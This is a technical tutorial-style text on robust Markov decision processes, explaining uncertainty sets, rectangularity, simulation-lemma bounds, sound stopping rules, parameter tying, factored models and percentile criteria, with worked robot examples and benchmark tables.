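The recursion takes a minimum over $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ for every state and action in every sweep, so the minimization has to be fast. For intervals and L1 balls, Suilen and colleagues describe procedures that require little more than sorting the successor states by value.

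Suppose the robot stands at a junction from which it can crash (value 0), enter a side passage (value 0.5) or reach the corridor (value 0.9). In 100 visits, these outcomes occurred 20, 30 and 50 times, so the estimated value is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.60. If we split a permitted error probability of 0.05 equally among the three outcomes, each Hoeffding interval has a half-width of 0.155.

With interval bounds on the transition probabilities, the adversary assigns every successor its lower bound, then adds the remaining probability to the worst successors first. The lower bounds add up to 0.535, which leaves 0.465 to distribute. The adversary adds 0.310 to the crash, which brings it to its upper bound, and the last 0.155 to the side passage, so the corridor stays at its lower bound.

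| Successor | Value | Frequency | Interval | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 0 | 0.20 | 0.045 to 0.355 | 0.355 |
| Side passage | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.145 to 0.455 | 0.300 |
| Corridor | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.345 to 0.655 | 0.345 |

The worst value is 0.300 × 0.5 + 0.345 × 0.9, about 0.46. No other choice gives a lower value, because any other choice leaves some probability on a better successor while a worse one still has room, and moving that probability would lower the value. When rewards depend on the successor, the adversary sorts successors by reward plus discounted value. The order can change as the values change, so the software has to sort again in each sweep.

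For an L1 ball of radius $d$, the adversary starts from the observed frequencies, adds $d/2$ to the probability of the worst successor and takes the same amount from the best one. If the best has too little, the adversary takes the rest from the next best. Weissman's inequality gives $d = 0.31$ here, so the adversary moves a probability of 0.155 from the corridor to the crash. The resulting distribution is the same as the one in the table, because with three successors, three Hoeffding intervals that share the error equally describe the same set as the Weissman ball. With four or more successors, the sets differ.

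The recursion also works for sets of other shapes, including the total-variation and chi-square sets that analysts use for changed conditions. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) shows that the inner step takes polynomial time for any set described by linear constraints and for balls in many other norms.

### Rectangularity

The second step of the proof assembles a model from distributions that the adversary chose separately for each state and action. An uncertainty set is rectangular if it contains every model assembled this way. The name comes from rectangles in the plane, where any permitted $x$ can be paired with any permitted $y$. Intervals and L1 balls built separately for each state and action form a rectangular set.

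If the set is not rectangular, the recursion still gives a valid certificate, because the first step of the proof does not use the assembled model. But the assembled model may lie outside the set, and the certificate is then lower than the true worst case.

Suppose a traffic light is green with an unknown probability $p$ between 0.4 and 0.6, and the robot succeeds only if the light is green at one crossing and red at a later one. For any single $p$, the chance of success is $p(1-p)$, which is at least 0.24. A rectangular adversary can choose a different $p$ at each crossing, even though the real light has only one. It can set $p$ to 0.4 at the first crossing and 0.6 at the second, which lowers the chance of success to $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$.

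The same thing happens on a smaller scale to the delivery robot if both its steps cross the same kind of floor and so have the same success probability. The start interval excludes anything below 0.805, yet the adversary uses 0.791 in the corridor. A single probability for both steps would give a bound of 0.805², or about 0.648. Schnitzer and colleagues describe a Mars rover that receives commands over two satellite channels. The channels are the same everywhere, but separate intervals for each position ignore this. Their relaxations keep part of this dependence and remain valid. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2025) does the same for models built from separate components.

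The recursion also lets the adversary choose new transition probabilities on each visit to a state, while a fixed environment has the same probabilities every time. Iyengar showed that this extra freedom doesn't change the worst-case value for rectangular sets and discounted returns over an infinite horizon. With a finite horizon it can, because the worst transition probabilities may depend on how much time remains. The certificate is again valid but may be too low.

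Computing the exact worst case over a set that isn't rectangular is NP-hard in general, so a fast method for it would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Grand-Clément proves this using the Hamiltonian cycle problem, the problem of deciding whether a network of one-way roads has a round trip that visits every town exactly once. In the proof, each town is a state with only one action, and the robot earns 1 whenever it is in its home town. The adversary picks the transition probabilities along the roads and tries to delay each return home. Its choices at different towns are linked, because the probabilities of entering each town must add up to 1, just as those of leaving it do.

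With $n$ towns, this constraint keeps the average time between visits home to at most $n$ steps. Discounting makes irregular returns worth more than regular ones with the same average, so the adversary does best if the robot comes home after exactly $n$ steps every time. That is possible only if the round trip exists. The worst-case return is therefore $1/(1-\gamma^n)$ if there is such a trip and higher if there isn't. For four towns and a discount of 0.9, deciding whether the worst case is 2.91 or slightly more means solving the road problem. The uncertainty set in this proof is convex and has only linear constraints, so the difficulty comes entirely from the link between states. Without that link, the adversary could send the robot into a loop away from home, and the recursion would find this easily.

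### How small errors build up over the horizon

If a robot has to complete 20 steps and each succeeds with probability 0.99, it finishes 82% of its runs. With 0.98 per step it finishes 67%, so an error of 0.01 in each step's probability produces an error of 15 percentage points in the predicted completion rate.

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration, bounds this effect in general. Take two models with the same rewards, all between 0 and 1, and suppose that under the policy their next-state distributions differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in L1 distance in every state. Write $V$ and $\hat V$ for the policy's values on the two models, and $P$ and $\hat P$ for their transition matrices under the policy. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives

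$$V - \hat V = \gamma P (V - \hat V) + \gamma (P - \hat P)\hat V .$$

Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference between $V$ and $\hat V$ in any state. The first term on the right is at most $\gamma\Delta$. In the second term, $\hat V$ lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. Moving $\varepsilon/2$ of the probability from the best state to the worst therefore changes the average by at most $\varepsilon/(2(1-\gamma))$. So

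$$\Delta \le \gamma\Delta + \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma)}, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \Delta \le \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma)^2} .$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ arises because an error can occur at every step, and the other because each error can affect all later rewards.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that this derivation counts some errors repeatedly. It lets a fresh $\varepsilon$ go wrong at each step even after the two models have nothing left in common. They track the overlap instead. At each step the two state distributions keep at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon/2$ of their overlap, so after $t$ steps they still share at least $(1-\varepsilon/2)^t$. Only the part they don't share can differ in reward, and summing over time gives

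$$\Delta \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon/2)} .$$

This bound is tight, because it holds with equality when one model stays forever in a state with reward 1 per step and the other has probability $\varepsilon/2$ per step of moving from that state to one with reward 0.

| Discount | L1 error $\varepsilon$ | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr | Largest possible return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
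| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 49.5 | 33.1 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 495 | 83.2 | 100 |

With an error of 0.01, the simulation lemma allows the value to be off by 4.5% of the largest possible return at a discount of 0.9, and by nearly half of it at 0.99. With an error of 0.1 and a discount of 0.99, the lemma is useless because its bound, 495, exceeds any possible return. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) calls the lemma's dependence on the horizon structurally tight. This is accurate when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1-\gamma$, but the exact bound levels off for larger errors.

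Estimating transition probabilities to within an L1 error of 0.01 also takes a lot of data. By Weissman's inequality, a single state with two possible successors needs about 74,000 visits for 95% confidence. Even then, with a discount factor of 0.99, the exact bound on the error in the policy's value is a third of the range of possible values.

Subtracting either bound from the value on the estimated model gives a valid certificate, but it is never higher than the robust value over the same L1 ball, because the bound must hold for every possible arrangement of rewards. The recursion uses the actual rewards, so if all the successors of an action have nearly the same value, errors in their probabilities hardly lower the robust value.

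### Computations that stop too early

The proofs so far concern the exact solution of the recursion, but software computes an approximation. Value iteration usually stops when a sweep changes no value by more than a small threshold. Meggendorfer and colleagues stress that without discounting, meeting this threshold does not bound how far the values are from the solution.

Suppose a patrolling robot crashes at each step with probability 0.0000004, finishes its patrol with probability 0.0000006, and otherwise continues. It eventually crashes in 40% of its patrols. Value iteration for the crash probability starts at 0, and the first sweep raises it to 0.0000004. If the program is set to stop once a sweep changes the value by less than 0.000001, it stops after this first sweep. Using the result as an upper bound on the crash probability would wrongly certify the patrol as almost perfectly safe.

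Whether early stopping is safe depends on the direction of the error. If the analyst starts from 0 and computes the probability of finishing, early stopping gives 0.0000006 when the truth is 0.6, which is a valid lower bound but too low to be useful. The bound is valid because $n$ sweeps of value iteration from 0 compute the worst-case probability of success within $n$ steps, which cannot exceed the worst-case probability without a step limit. The same holds for returns when no reward is negative. Early stopping is unsafe for crash probabilities and costs, where the guarantee has to be an upper bound, and for any iteration that starts from a guess above the solution.

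With a discount factor $\gamma < 1$, if one more sweep would change no value by more than $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$, every value is within $\varepsilon$ of the solution, so the analyst can subtract $\varepsilon$ and certify the result. At a discount factor of 0.99, a precision of 0.01 requires changes of at most 0.0001. If she stopped at changes of 0.01, the values could be off by as much as 1.

She can also check a finished answer without trusting the program that produced it. If $v(s)$ is at most the right-hand side of the robust recursion in every state, then $v$ is at most the robust value everywhere. One sweep over the states in exact arithmetic tests this inequality without rounding errors. The check needs a discount factor below 1. Without discounting, a claimed success probability of 1 would pass for a robot that waits forever in the same place, because the recursion sets the value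 of waiting now equal to the value of waiting one step later.

For goals without discounting or a deadline, sound methods compute a lower and an upper bound together and stop when the two are close. The upper bound can get stuck. Meggendorfer and colleagues give an example in which an agent can either stay in a loop or leave and collect a reward of 1. If the upper bound starts at 5, staying still appears to be worth 5 after every sweep, so the bound never falls. Their algorithm merges such loops into single states and removes the option to stay, after which both bounds converge. The simplest version assumes that the adversary cannot change which successors are possible. Intervals that start at 0 break this assumption and let the adversary trap the agent in part of a loop. The paper has a separate method for these intervals when the goal is to maximise total reward.

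Other methods obtain the upper bound differently. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) also computes the probability that a run is still undecided after $k$ steps, and uses it to bound how much later steps can add to the value. Optimistic value iteration guesses an upper bound from the lower one and then verifies the guess. Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues compare the main algorithms for ordinary MDPs, in floating-point and exact arithmetic, in *The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms* (2026). They consider value iteration, including the optimistic version, a sensible default.

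### Software

PRISM has supported interval MDPs since version 4.8 (July 2023). The current version, 4.11, came out on 9 October 2026 and added discounted rewards and a linear-programming method for ordinary MDPs (PRISM, 2026). Storm added interval models and robust value iteration in version 1.9.0 (Storm, 2024). Version 1.13.0 can also check interval models over a bounded number of steps, and its Python interface now supports exact intervals (Storm, 2026). *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk and colleagues, 2026) provides a tutorial that includes interval MDPs. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) covers several agents who act at the same time and extends PRISM-games, a sister program of PRISM.

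In December 2024, Meggendorfer and colleagues found that two tools that support interval models, PRISM and the Julia package IntervalMDP.jl, solved them with a stopping rule that does not guarantee an accurate result. Their prototype, built on the tool PET, returns lower and upper bounds for interval, L1 and L2 sets, and it solved models with a million states in under a minute. Anyone certifying a crash probability or a cost with another tool needs to know which stopping rule their version uses for uncertain models, because a sound method for ordinary MDPs may not carry over.

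### Continuous state spaces

A drone's position and speed vary continuously, so no table can hold a value for every state. The usual approach is to fit a function, such as a weighted sum of features, and refit it after each sweep. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*, explain that the values can then diverge, even with a linear fit. The robust sweep shrinks the largest error over all states, but refitting controls the average squared error, so the two steps combined may not shrink either error. Earlier work avoided this by requiring a small discount factor or an uncertainty set whose width is of order $1-\gamma$.

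Li and colleagues remove both restrictions for sets built from a finite list of models that the analyst can simulate. The adversary can mix these models in different proportions in each state. Their method estimates a policy's robust value to within $\varepsilon$ with high probability. The number of samples it needs grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$ and does not depend on the size of the state space.

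To get a certified value from this estimate, the analyst has to bound the error of the fitted function by other means and subtract it. The mixtures also have to include the true model. In one of the paper's examples, customers arrive at a warehouse at an unknown rate, which the list represents by a low, a normal and a peak rate. If the true rate lies between two of these, the containment argument does not apply. No mixture reproduces that rate, because switching at random between slow and busy days makes demand more variable than a steady rate with the same average.

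The analyst can also reduce the continuous model to a finite one with interval probabilities, wide enough to cover everything the simplification leaves out. *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction (extended version)* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and Petri, 2026) does this for continuous-time systems in which random timers control when events occur. The recursion and the sound stopping rules then apply to the finite model, but the analyst must prove that the intervals are wide enough.

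## How far the certified value falls below true performance, and how to narrow the gap

Hoeffding intervals computed from the robot's log of 200 runs certify a success probability of at least 0.637, while the true probability is 0.81. The certificate is correct, but a manager who needs 75% of deliveries to succeed would reject the policy even though it meets her requirement.

### Four numbers

The log also contained a few attempts at creeping through the corridor, with a lower bound of 0.62. That bound corresponds to 19 successes in 20 attempts. Suppose creeping really does work 95% of the time. Four numbers then matter:

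| Number | Robot | Can the analyst compute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Certified value of driving | 0.637 | Yes |
| Value of driving on the estimated model | 0.82 | Yes |
| Nominal performance of driving | 0.81 | No |
| Best value attainable on the true model | 0.855 | No |

The last figure, 0.855 (0.9 × 0.95), is for a robot that drives from the start and creeps through the corridor. It exceeds the certified value by 0.218. Of this gap, 0.173 comes from uncertainty about driving, which a better bound can reduce without changing the policy. The other 0.045 is a real loss in performance, because the analyst chose the action with the better lower bound.

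Papers define the "gap" differently. Petrik and Russell compare the certified value with the best value on the true model. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, compare it with the best value on an average of plausible models. In *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, Schnitzer and colleagues report the difference between a policy's best and worst values over the uncertainty set, divided by the policy's true value. Percentage gaps from these papers therefore can't be compared with one another.

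### Where the robot loses 0.18

The table starts from the estimated value and adds one source of caution at a time, using Hoeffding intervals.

| Calculation | Value | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both probabilities at their recorded frequencies | 0.820 | |
| Start at the lower end of its own 95% interval | 0.733 | 0.087 |
| Corridor at the lower end of its own 95% interval too | 0.651 | 0.082 |
| The 5% error divided between the two intervals | 0.637 | 0.014 |

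The losses add up to 0.183. The certified value is only 0.173 below the robot's true performance because this log happens to overstate that performance by 0.01.

Interval width accounts for most of the loss, and much of that width comes from Hoeffding's formula. Using Clopper–Pearson intervals on the same log raises the certified value to 0.717. The robot's certificate uses only lower bounds, yet each interval allots half its permitted error to an upper bound. If the analyst decides before reading the log to allot all of it to the lower bound, the certified value rises to 0.651 with Hoeffding and 0.730 with Clopper–Pearson. She can do this only where she knows in advance which direction is worse.

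Dividing the allowed error between two intervals lowers the certified value only slightly, and the loss grows slowly as intervals are added. Letting the adversary choose the worst value in every interval at once lowers it more. The third row of the table assumes that both frequencies are too high by their full margin in the same log, which rarely happens when the errors are independent. This pessimism builds up over a long horizon. For a route of 20 steps, each with 20 failures in 2,000 visits, the estimated completion rate is 0.99²⁰, about 0.818, with a standard error of only about 0.008. But the certified value is about 0.685, because the adversary sets all 20 steps to their Clopper–Pearson lower bounds at once. Independent errors partly cancel, so their combined effect grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, while the adversary's total grows in proportion to the number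 of steps.

### What more data can do

If the log held 20,000 runs and the frequencies equalled the true probabilities, the Hoeffding lower bounds would be 0.8895 and 0.8890, and the certified value would be about 0.791. With 200 runs and the same frequencies, the certified value would be 0.628. A hundred times the data therefore cuts the gap from 0.182 to 0.019, close to the tenfold reduction expected when widths shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of visits. Error division, the adversary's freedom and the horizon all multiply or add up those widths, so their contributions shrink at the same rate, and halving the gap takes about four times the data.

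These are counts of visits to the state, not of runs. If only one run in a thousand reaches a state, 20,000 runs give it 20 visits.

The loss from a cautious choice of policy behaves differently. It stays at 0.045 until creeping has a better lower bound than driving, which would take about 90 attempts at the same success rate, and then it disappears. If the behaviour policy never creeps, no number of runs removes it. (A deployment radius adds a loss that more data doesn't remove either.)

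An analyst who can't collect four times as much data needs knowledge from other sources to narrow the gap. The methods below differ mainly in what the analyst must know to use them.

### Pooling transitions that share a probability

If the start and the corridor have the same floor, both steps may have the same success probability $p$. The analyst can then pool their counts, which Schnitzer and colleagues call parameter tying. The pooled interval is narrower because it uses more attempts and no longer shares the permitted error with a second interval. Across the two steps, the robot's log has 346 successes in 382 attempts, a frequency of 0.906. With the full 5% error, Hoeffding's lower bound is 0.836, and the certified value seems to rise from 0.637 to 0.836², about 0.70.

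That calculation treats the number of attempts, 382, as fixed in advance, but it is 200 plus the number of runs that reached the corridor, so it depends on the outcomes being counted. The separate corridor interval doesn't have this problem. Schnitzer and colleagues state that the pooled successes follow a binomial distribution. This is true if a simulator supplies a fixed number of draws for each transition, but their experiments record trajectories.

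A crude repair divides the error probability among all 201 counts that could have occurred, from 200 to 400. The margin then grows from 0.069 to 0.108, the lower bound falls to 0.797, and the certified value is 0.636, which eliminates the entire gain from pooling.

Less wasteful repairs all treat the attempts, in the order they happened, as entries read from a single sequence of independent draws.

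By the maximal form of Hoeffding's inequality, the number of successes at some point in a log of at most 400 attempts exceeds its expected value by $t$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2t^2/400}$. Allowing an error probability of 2.5% on each side gives $t = 27.2$. At 382 attempts, the margin is 27.2/382, or 0.071, hardly more than the uncorrected margin. The betting construction used earlier for the corridor also holds at every count and gives a tighter bound. Alternatively, the analyst can decide before opening the log to use only the first 350 attempts, and to certify 0 if there are fewer. Clopper–Pearson is then valid.

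| Method | Lower bound on $p$ | Certified value |
|---|---|---|
| Separate Hoeffding intervals | 0.805 and 0.791 | 0.637 |
| Pooled Hoeffding, count treated as fixed | 0.836 | 0.699 |
| Pooled Hoeffding, error divided among 201 counts | 0.797 | 0.636 |
| Pooled, maximal form of Hoeffding | 0.834 | 0.696 |
| Pooled, betting construction | 0.844 | 0.712 |
| First 350 attempts, Clopper–Pearson (if 317 succeed) | 0.870 | 0.757 |

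So the uncorrected 0.699 was nearly right, though the usual argument doesn't explain why. A normal approximation suggests that the uncorrected interval misses in under 1% of logs whatever $p$ is, because Hoeffding's formula makes the interval much wider than necessary. An exact interval lacks that extra width to absorb the error. Separate Clopper–Pearson intervals certify 0.717, more than most of the pooled methods. The analyst should therefore replace Hoeffding's formula before relying on an assumption about the floor.

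A bound based on a wrong pooling assumption can hold in a small log and fail in a large one. Suppose the start really succeeds with probability 0.98 and the corridor with 0.60, so that the policy's nominal performance is 0.588. The pooled frequency settles near 0.792. After 200 runs, the uncorrected pooled bound is typically about 0.52, which is valid only because the interval is wide. After 20,000 runs it is about 0.616, which is too high, and the same will happen in nearly every log of that size. More data tighten a certificate and leave it valid when it doesn't assume pooling, but under a false pooling assumption they narrow the interval until the bound exceeds the true performance. An easy remedy in this case is to compute the two intervals separately before pooling and check whether they overlap. Overlap doesn't prove that the probabilities are equal, but a clear separation rules it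 out.

### Projecting intervals onto shared parameters

Pooling requires two transitions to have exactly the same probability. Often their probabilities differ but depend on the same unknown quantities. For example, the Mars rover receives commands over two satellite channels, and its chance of receiving a command at each position is a weighted sum of the channels' unknown reliabilities, $v_1\theta_1 + v_2\theta_2$, with known weights $v_1$ and $v_2$.

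Schnitzer and colleagues turn each interval into a constraint on these parameters. Suppose that near one crater only the first channel matters, and the data put $\theta_1$ between 0.8 and 1. Near another, only the second matters, and $\theta_2$ lies between 0.6 and 0.8. Halfway between them the two channels count equally, but the log contains no visits there. If the midpoint is treated separately, its interval is 0 to 1, and any route through it has a certified value of 0. But every pair of reliabilities that fits the other two intervals gives the midpoint a probability between 0.7 and 0.9. This step doesn't lower the overall confidence, because the true parameters satisfy all the constraints whenever all the original intervals are right.

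Finding the worst single choice of parameters for the whole model is hard, because the resulting set is not rectangular. The paper gives three ways to enlarge the set until the robust recursion applies:

- The adversary picks parameters from the permitted region again for each state and action. This stays closest to the original set but requires solving a linear program for every state and action in every sweep.
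- The analyst computes the smallest and largest value of each distinct formula over the region, once, and uses these as ordinary intervals.
- She computes a range for each parameter and then bounds every formula from those ranges. This is cheap when there are few parameters, but it forgets how they constrain one another, and the result can be looser than the intervals she started with.

If a model multiplies parameters together, the constraints would be nonlinear, so the method replaces each product $xy$ with linear inequalities, called a McCormick envelope, that all permitted $x$ and $y$ satisfy. For example, if $x \ge a$ and $y \ge b$, then $(x-a)(y-b) \ge 0$, so $xy \ge bx + ay - ab$. This replacement can only enlarge the set, so the certificate remains valid.

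In their experiments, Schnitzer and colleagues sampled 100,000 trajectories under a uniformly random policy. At 99.9% confidence, they then bounded the value of the policy that is optimal on the true model. The intervals in the second column already use pooling.

| Largest instance of each benchmark, except for the smallest rover | Pooled intervals only | Range computed for each formula | Parameters chosen for each state and action |
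|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (probability) | 0.628 to 0.920 | 0.754 to 0.850 | 0.769 to 0.838 |
| Mars rover (probability) | 0 to 0.797 | 0.488 to 0.515 | over 2 hours |
| Betting game (reward) | 17.5 to 263 | 56.5 to 65.5 | 56.5 to 65.5 |
| Glider (reward) | 66.4 to 35,254 | 75.6 to 76.0 | over 2 hours |
| Parallel betting (reward) | 13 to 110 | over 2 hours | over 2 hours |

With the same data, the rover's certificate improved from worthless to within 0.03 of its upper bound. Computing a range for each formula is the best default because it nearly matched the slower method wherever both finished. On the aircraft model, it took 883 seconds, while the slower method took 4,464. Computing a range for each formula failed on the largest parallel betting game, which has 185,209 distinct formulas. Bounding the game's three parameters instead, which takes less computation, gave a range of 25.4 to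 31.7. On another benchmark, with five parameters, bounding the parameters gave a range of 16.6 to 5,422, much wider than the 38.4 to 49.3 from plain intervals without projection.

The analyst has to know the formulas, but the method includes a partial check on them. If the formulas are right, the permitted region contains the true parameters whenever all the intervals are right, so it is empty with probability at most $\delta$. An empty region is therefore evidence against the formulas, and the paper recommends falling back on the original intervals. Those intervals are only safe if they don't rest on a false pooling assumption themselves. Pooling happens before the check, so it can also average away the conflict that the check is meant to detect.

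A region can also be nearly empty. If one position implies that a channel's reliability is between 0.70 and 0.80, and another that it is between 0.79 and 0.90, the method concludes that it lies between 0.79 and 0.80. Such a narrow range may well be a sign that the formula is wrong, rather than that the reliability is known precisely. The check also can't detect a wrong formula where there are no data. If a hill blocks both channels at the rover's unvisited midpoint, the true probability there might be 0.2, but the method still certifies 0.7 because the log contains no evidence against it.

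### Factored models

Many systems consist of parts that change separately. If two robots each move among 100 locations, their joint model has 10,000 states. A flat learner, which ignores this structure, has to estimate what happens in each state. If each robot's movement depends only on its own location and action, a learner that uses the structure has only 200 locations to learn about, 100 for each robot. It can also use every visit a robot makes to a location, wherever the other robot was. As with pooling, each interval is based on more data, and the permitted error is divided among fewer estimates.

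In *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*, Schnitzer and colleagues build an uncertainty set for each part and combine them. Combining them by multiplying interval bounds can allow joint probabilities that violate the original intervals. Suppose one part changes with probability $p$ between 0.2 and 0.6, and another with probability $q$ between 0.1 and 0.3. Multiplying the bounds gives an interval for each of the four joint outcomes. The adversary may then give probability 0.18 to both parts changing, 0.14 to only the first, 0.24 to only the second and 0.44 to neither. Each number lies within its interval, but together they make the second part change with probability 0.18 + 0.24 = 0.42, above its upper bound of 0.3.

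The exact worst case always combines an extreme distribution of one part with an extreme distribution of the other, so a program could find it by trying every combination, but the number of combinations can grow exponentially. McCormick envelopes again give a fast approximation. On seven benchmarks, with every interval extended by 0.025 on each side, they matched the exact robust value to the reported precision, while multiplying the bounds gave a value 8% to 36% worse. On the aircraft benchmark, the exact method took 2,536 seconds to find a robust success probability of 0.73, and McCormick envelopes found the same value in 44 seconds. Multiplying the bounds took 6 seconds but gave 0.65. With four times the uncertainty, multiplying the bounds gave 0.004, while the exact value was 0.04.

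The next table shows how many trajectories each learner needed to match the 99.99% confidence guarantee that the flat learner reached after a million.

| Benchmark | Guarantee | L1 balls | Multiplied bounds | McCormick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (probability) | 0.50 | 300,000 | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Frozen lake (expected steps, fewer is better) | 72.84 | 120,000 | 36,000 | 16,000 |
| Stock trading (reward) | 3.90 | 550,000 | 150,000 | 70,000 |
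| Computer network (reward) | 35.34 | 750,000 | 45,000 | 13,000 |
| Two drones (probability) | 0.07 | 9,600 | 21,000 | 1,300 |

The largest saving, a factor of nearly 800 for the drones, is for an unusable guarantee, so the savings of 14 to 77 times on the other benchmarks are more informative. In these experiments the learner changed its sampling policy as results came in, but the paper uses Clopper–Pearson intervals, which assume a fixed number of visits. A strict certificate would need intervals that hold at every visit count, which would slightly reduce the gain for all the methods.

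This assumes independence. Suppose two robots carry copies of the same document, and each arrives with probability 0.9. If their failures are independent, at least one copy arrives with probability 1 − 0.1², or 0.99. If every failure is a power cut that stops both robots, the probability is 0.9. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence will only become more confident in 0.99 as she collects more data about each robot separately. She needs the joint counts, which show whether the robots fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Without them she can still certify 0.9, because the chance that at least one copy arrives is never less than the chance for either robot alone. None of the paper's experiments uses a wrong factorisation.

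### The percentile criterion

The remaining approach gives up the set of models, or at least the requirement that it contain the true one. It is usually Bayesian. The analyst starts from a prior over models, updates it on the log, and looks for the policy and the number $y$ that solve

$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\; y \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_{P \mid D}\left[\, V^\pi_P \ge y \,\right] \ge 1-\delta .$$

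This is the percentile criterion. With $\delta = 0.05$, the policy's value is at least $y$ on 95% of the models, weighted by posterior probability. Behzadian and colleagues report that Delage and Mannor, who studied the criterion in 2010, found it NP-hard to optimise. However, estimating $y$ for a fixed policy is easy. The analyst draws many models from the posterior, computes the policy's value on each, and takes the 5th percentile.

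For the robot, with a uniform prior on each step, this gives about 0.765. If she instead builds an interval for each step that excludes the lowest 2.5% of its posterior and takes the worst case, she gets about 0.73. Both numbers use the same prior, data and confidence level, but the second is lower because it assumes both steps are at their lower limits at the same time.

The gap can be larger when an action has several successors. Behzadian and colleagues give an example with one uncertain step and three outcomes, with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The posterior corresponds to weights of 10, 10 and 1. Most of the uncertainty is about how the probability divides between the first two outcomes, which doesn't matter because their rewards are equal. But an L1 ball has to be large enough to cover this irrelevant variation, and the adversary can use the whole radius to make the third outcome more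 likely. Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, report that at 80% confidence the ball guarantees 0.025 while the percentile criterion gives 0.17.

The comparison is sound, but 0.17 is too high. The return is $0.25 - 1.25\,p_3$, where $p_3$ is the probability of the bad outcome. Under this posterior, $p_3$ stays below $x$ with probability $1-(1-x)^{20}$. Setting this to 0.8 gives $x = 0.077$ and a return of 0.153. The model's return reaches 0.17 with a posterior probability of only 73%. Errors of this size are common when a percentile is estimated from 100 posterior samples, the number the paper drew to build the ball. A certificate computed from posterior samples needs either enough samples to keep this error small or an allowance for it.

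### Sets shaped by the value function

To optimise a policy, researchers approximate the percentile criterion with the robust recursion but change the sets. Petrik and Russell start from the observation that the recursion only needs

$$\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,v(s') \;\le\; \sum_{s'} P^*(s'|s,a)\,v(s')$$

for the values $v$ that it finally computes. The set has to contain some distribution at least as bad as the true one for those particular values. It doesn't have to contain the true distribution itself.

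The values and the sets depend on each other, so the algorithm starts with one guess at $v$, builds the smallest L1 balls that are safe for it, solves the recursion, and adds the resulting values to the list for which the balls must be safe. It repeats these steps until the balls are already safe for the newest values. It may never stop, in which case the analyst can use ordinary Bayesian regions for the states where the balls are still not safe.

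Petrik and Russell tested this on a single step with five possible next states, worth 1 to 5, and a target error of 5%. Certificates from Hoeffding regions and ordinary Bayesian regions were wrong in 0% of the simulated data sets, which suggests their bounds were looser than necessary. The new sets were wrong in about 5%, as intended. On RiverSwim, a small benchmark in which an agent swims against a current, the new sets gave a clearly tighter bound but had no violations, because the adversary is still too strong over many steps.

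Behzadian and colleagues change the set's shape while keeping the true distribution inside it. They prove that the shortfall from the best possible percentile guarantee is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the set's largest span. The span is the difference between the highest and lowest expected value that the set allows for one step. They therefore weight the successor states to make the set narrow in the direction that affects the value and wide in the others. Across five benchmarks, this reduced the loss by a factor of 2.8 on average.

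They also derived a version without a prior, for which they report an average improvement by a factor of 1.6. Nearly all of that comes from one benchmark, a machine-replacement problem, where L1 balls improved by a factor of 5.6, while the average on the other four is about 1.13. On a model of pest control, the loss only fell from 5.66 to 5.55 times the value on the average model, so the guarantee was useless both before and after.

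These shortcuts suit Bayesian guarantees better because a Bayesian analysis takes the log as given. The values computed from it are then fixed and only the model is random, so the set can be tailored to those values. A frequentist analysis treats the log as random, and a set tailored to values from the same log no longer has the stated error. Behzadian and colleagues require the weights to come from separate data in their frequentist theorems, although they also tried using the same data for both. Splitting the log in half meets this requirement but makes every interval about 41% wider, which can easily cancel a 13% improvement.

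Lobo and colleagues dispense with explicit sets. At each state and action, their recursion draws next-state distributions from the posterior, computes the expected value under each, and uses a low percentile of the results. For an overall error of $\delta$ and $S$ states, it takes the $\delta/S$ percentile. They prove that with plenty of data, any Bayesian region must extend further in some direction than the set their method implicitly uses. At the 5% level, the ratio is at least 1.9 for 5 states and 5.0 for 50, and it grows with the square root of the number of states. Their bound on the remaining shortfall, again for large data sets, is

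$$\frac{\sigma}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(S/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the amount of data and $\sigma$ measures how uncertain the one-step value is. With $\sigma$ fixed, going from 10 states to 1,000 raises this by 37%, while going from a discount of 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by ten.

Dividing $\delta$ by $S$ makes the number of posterior samples matter even more. With 50 states and $\delta = 0.05$, the recursion needs the 0.1 percentile. The smallest of 100 samples lies above that percentile 90% of the time, so a program that uses that sample instead will usually overstate the value.

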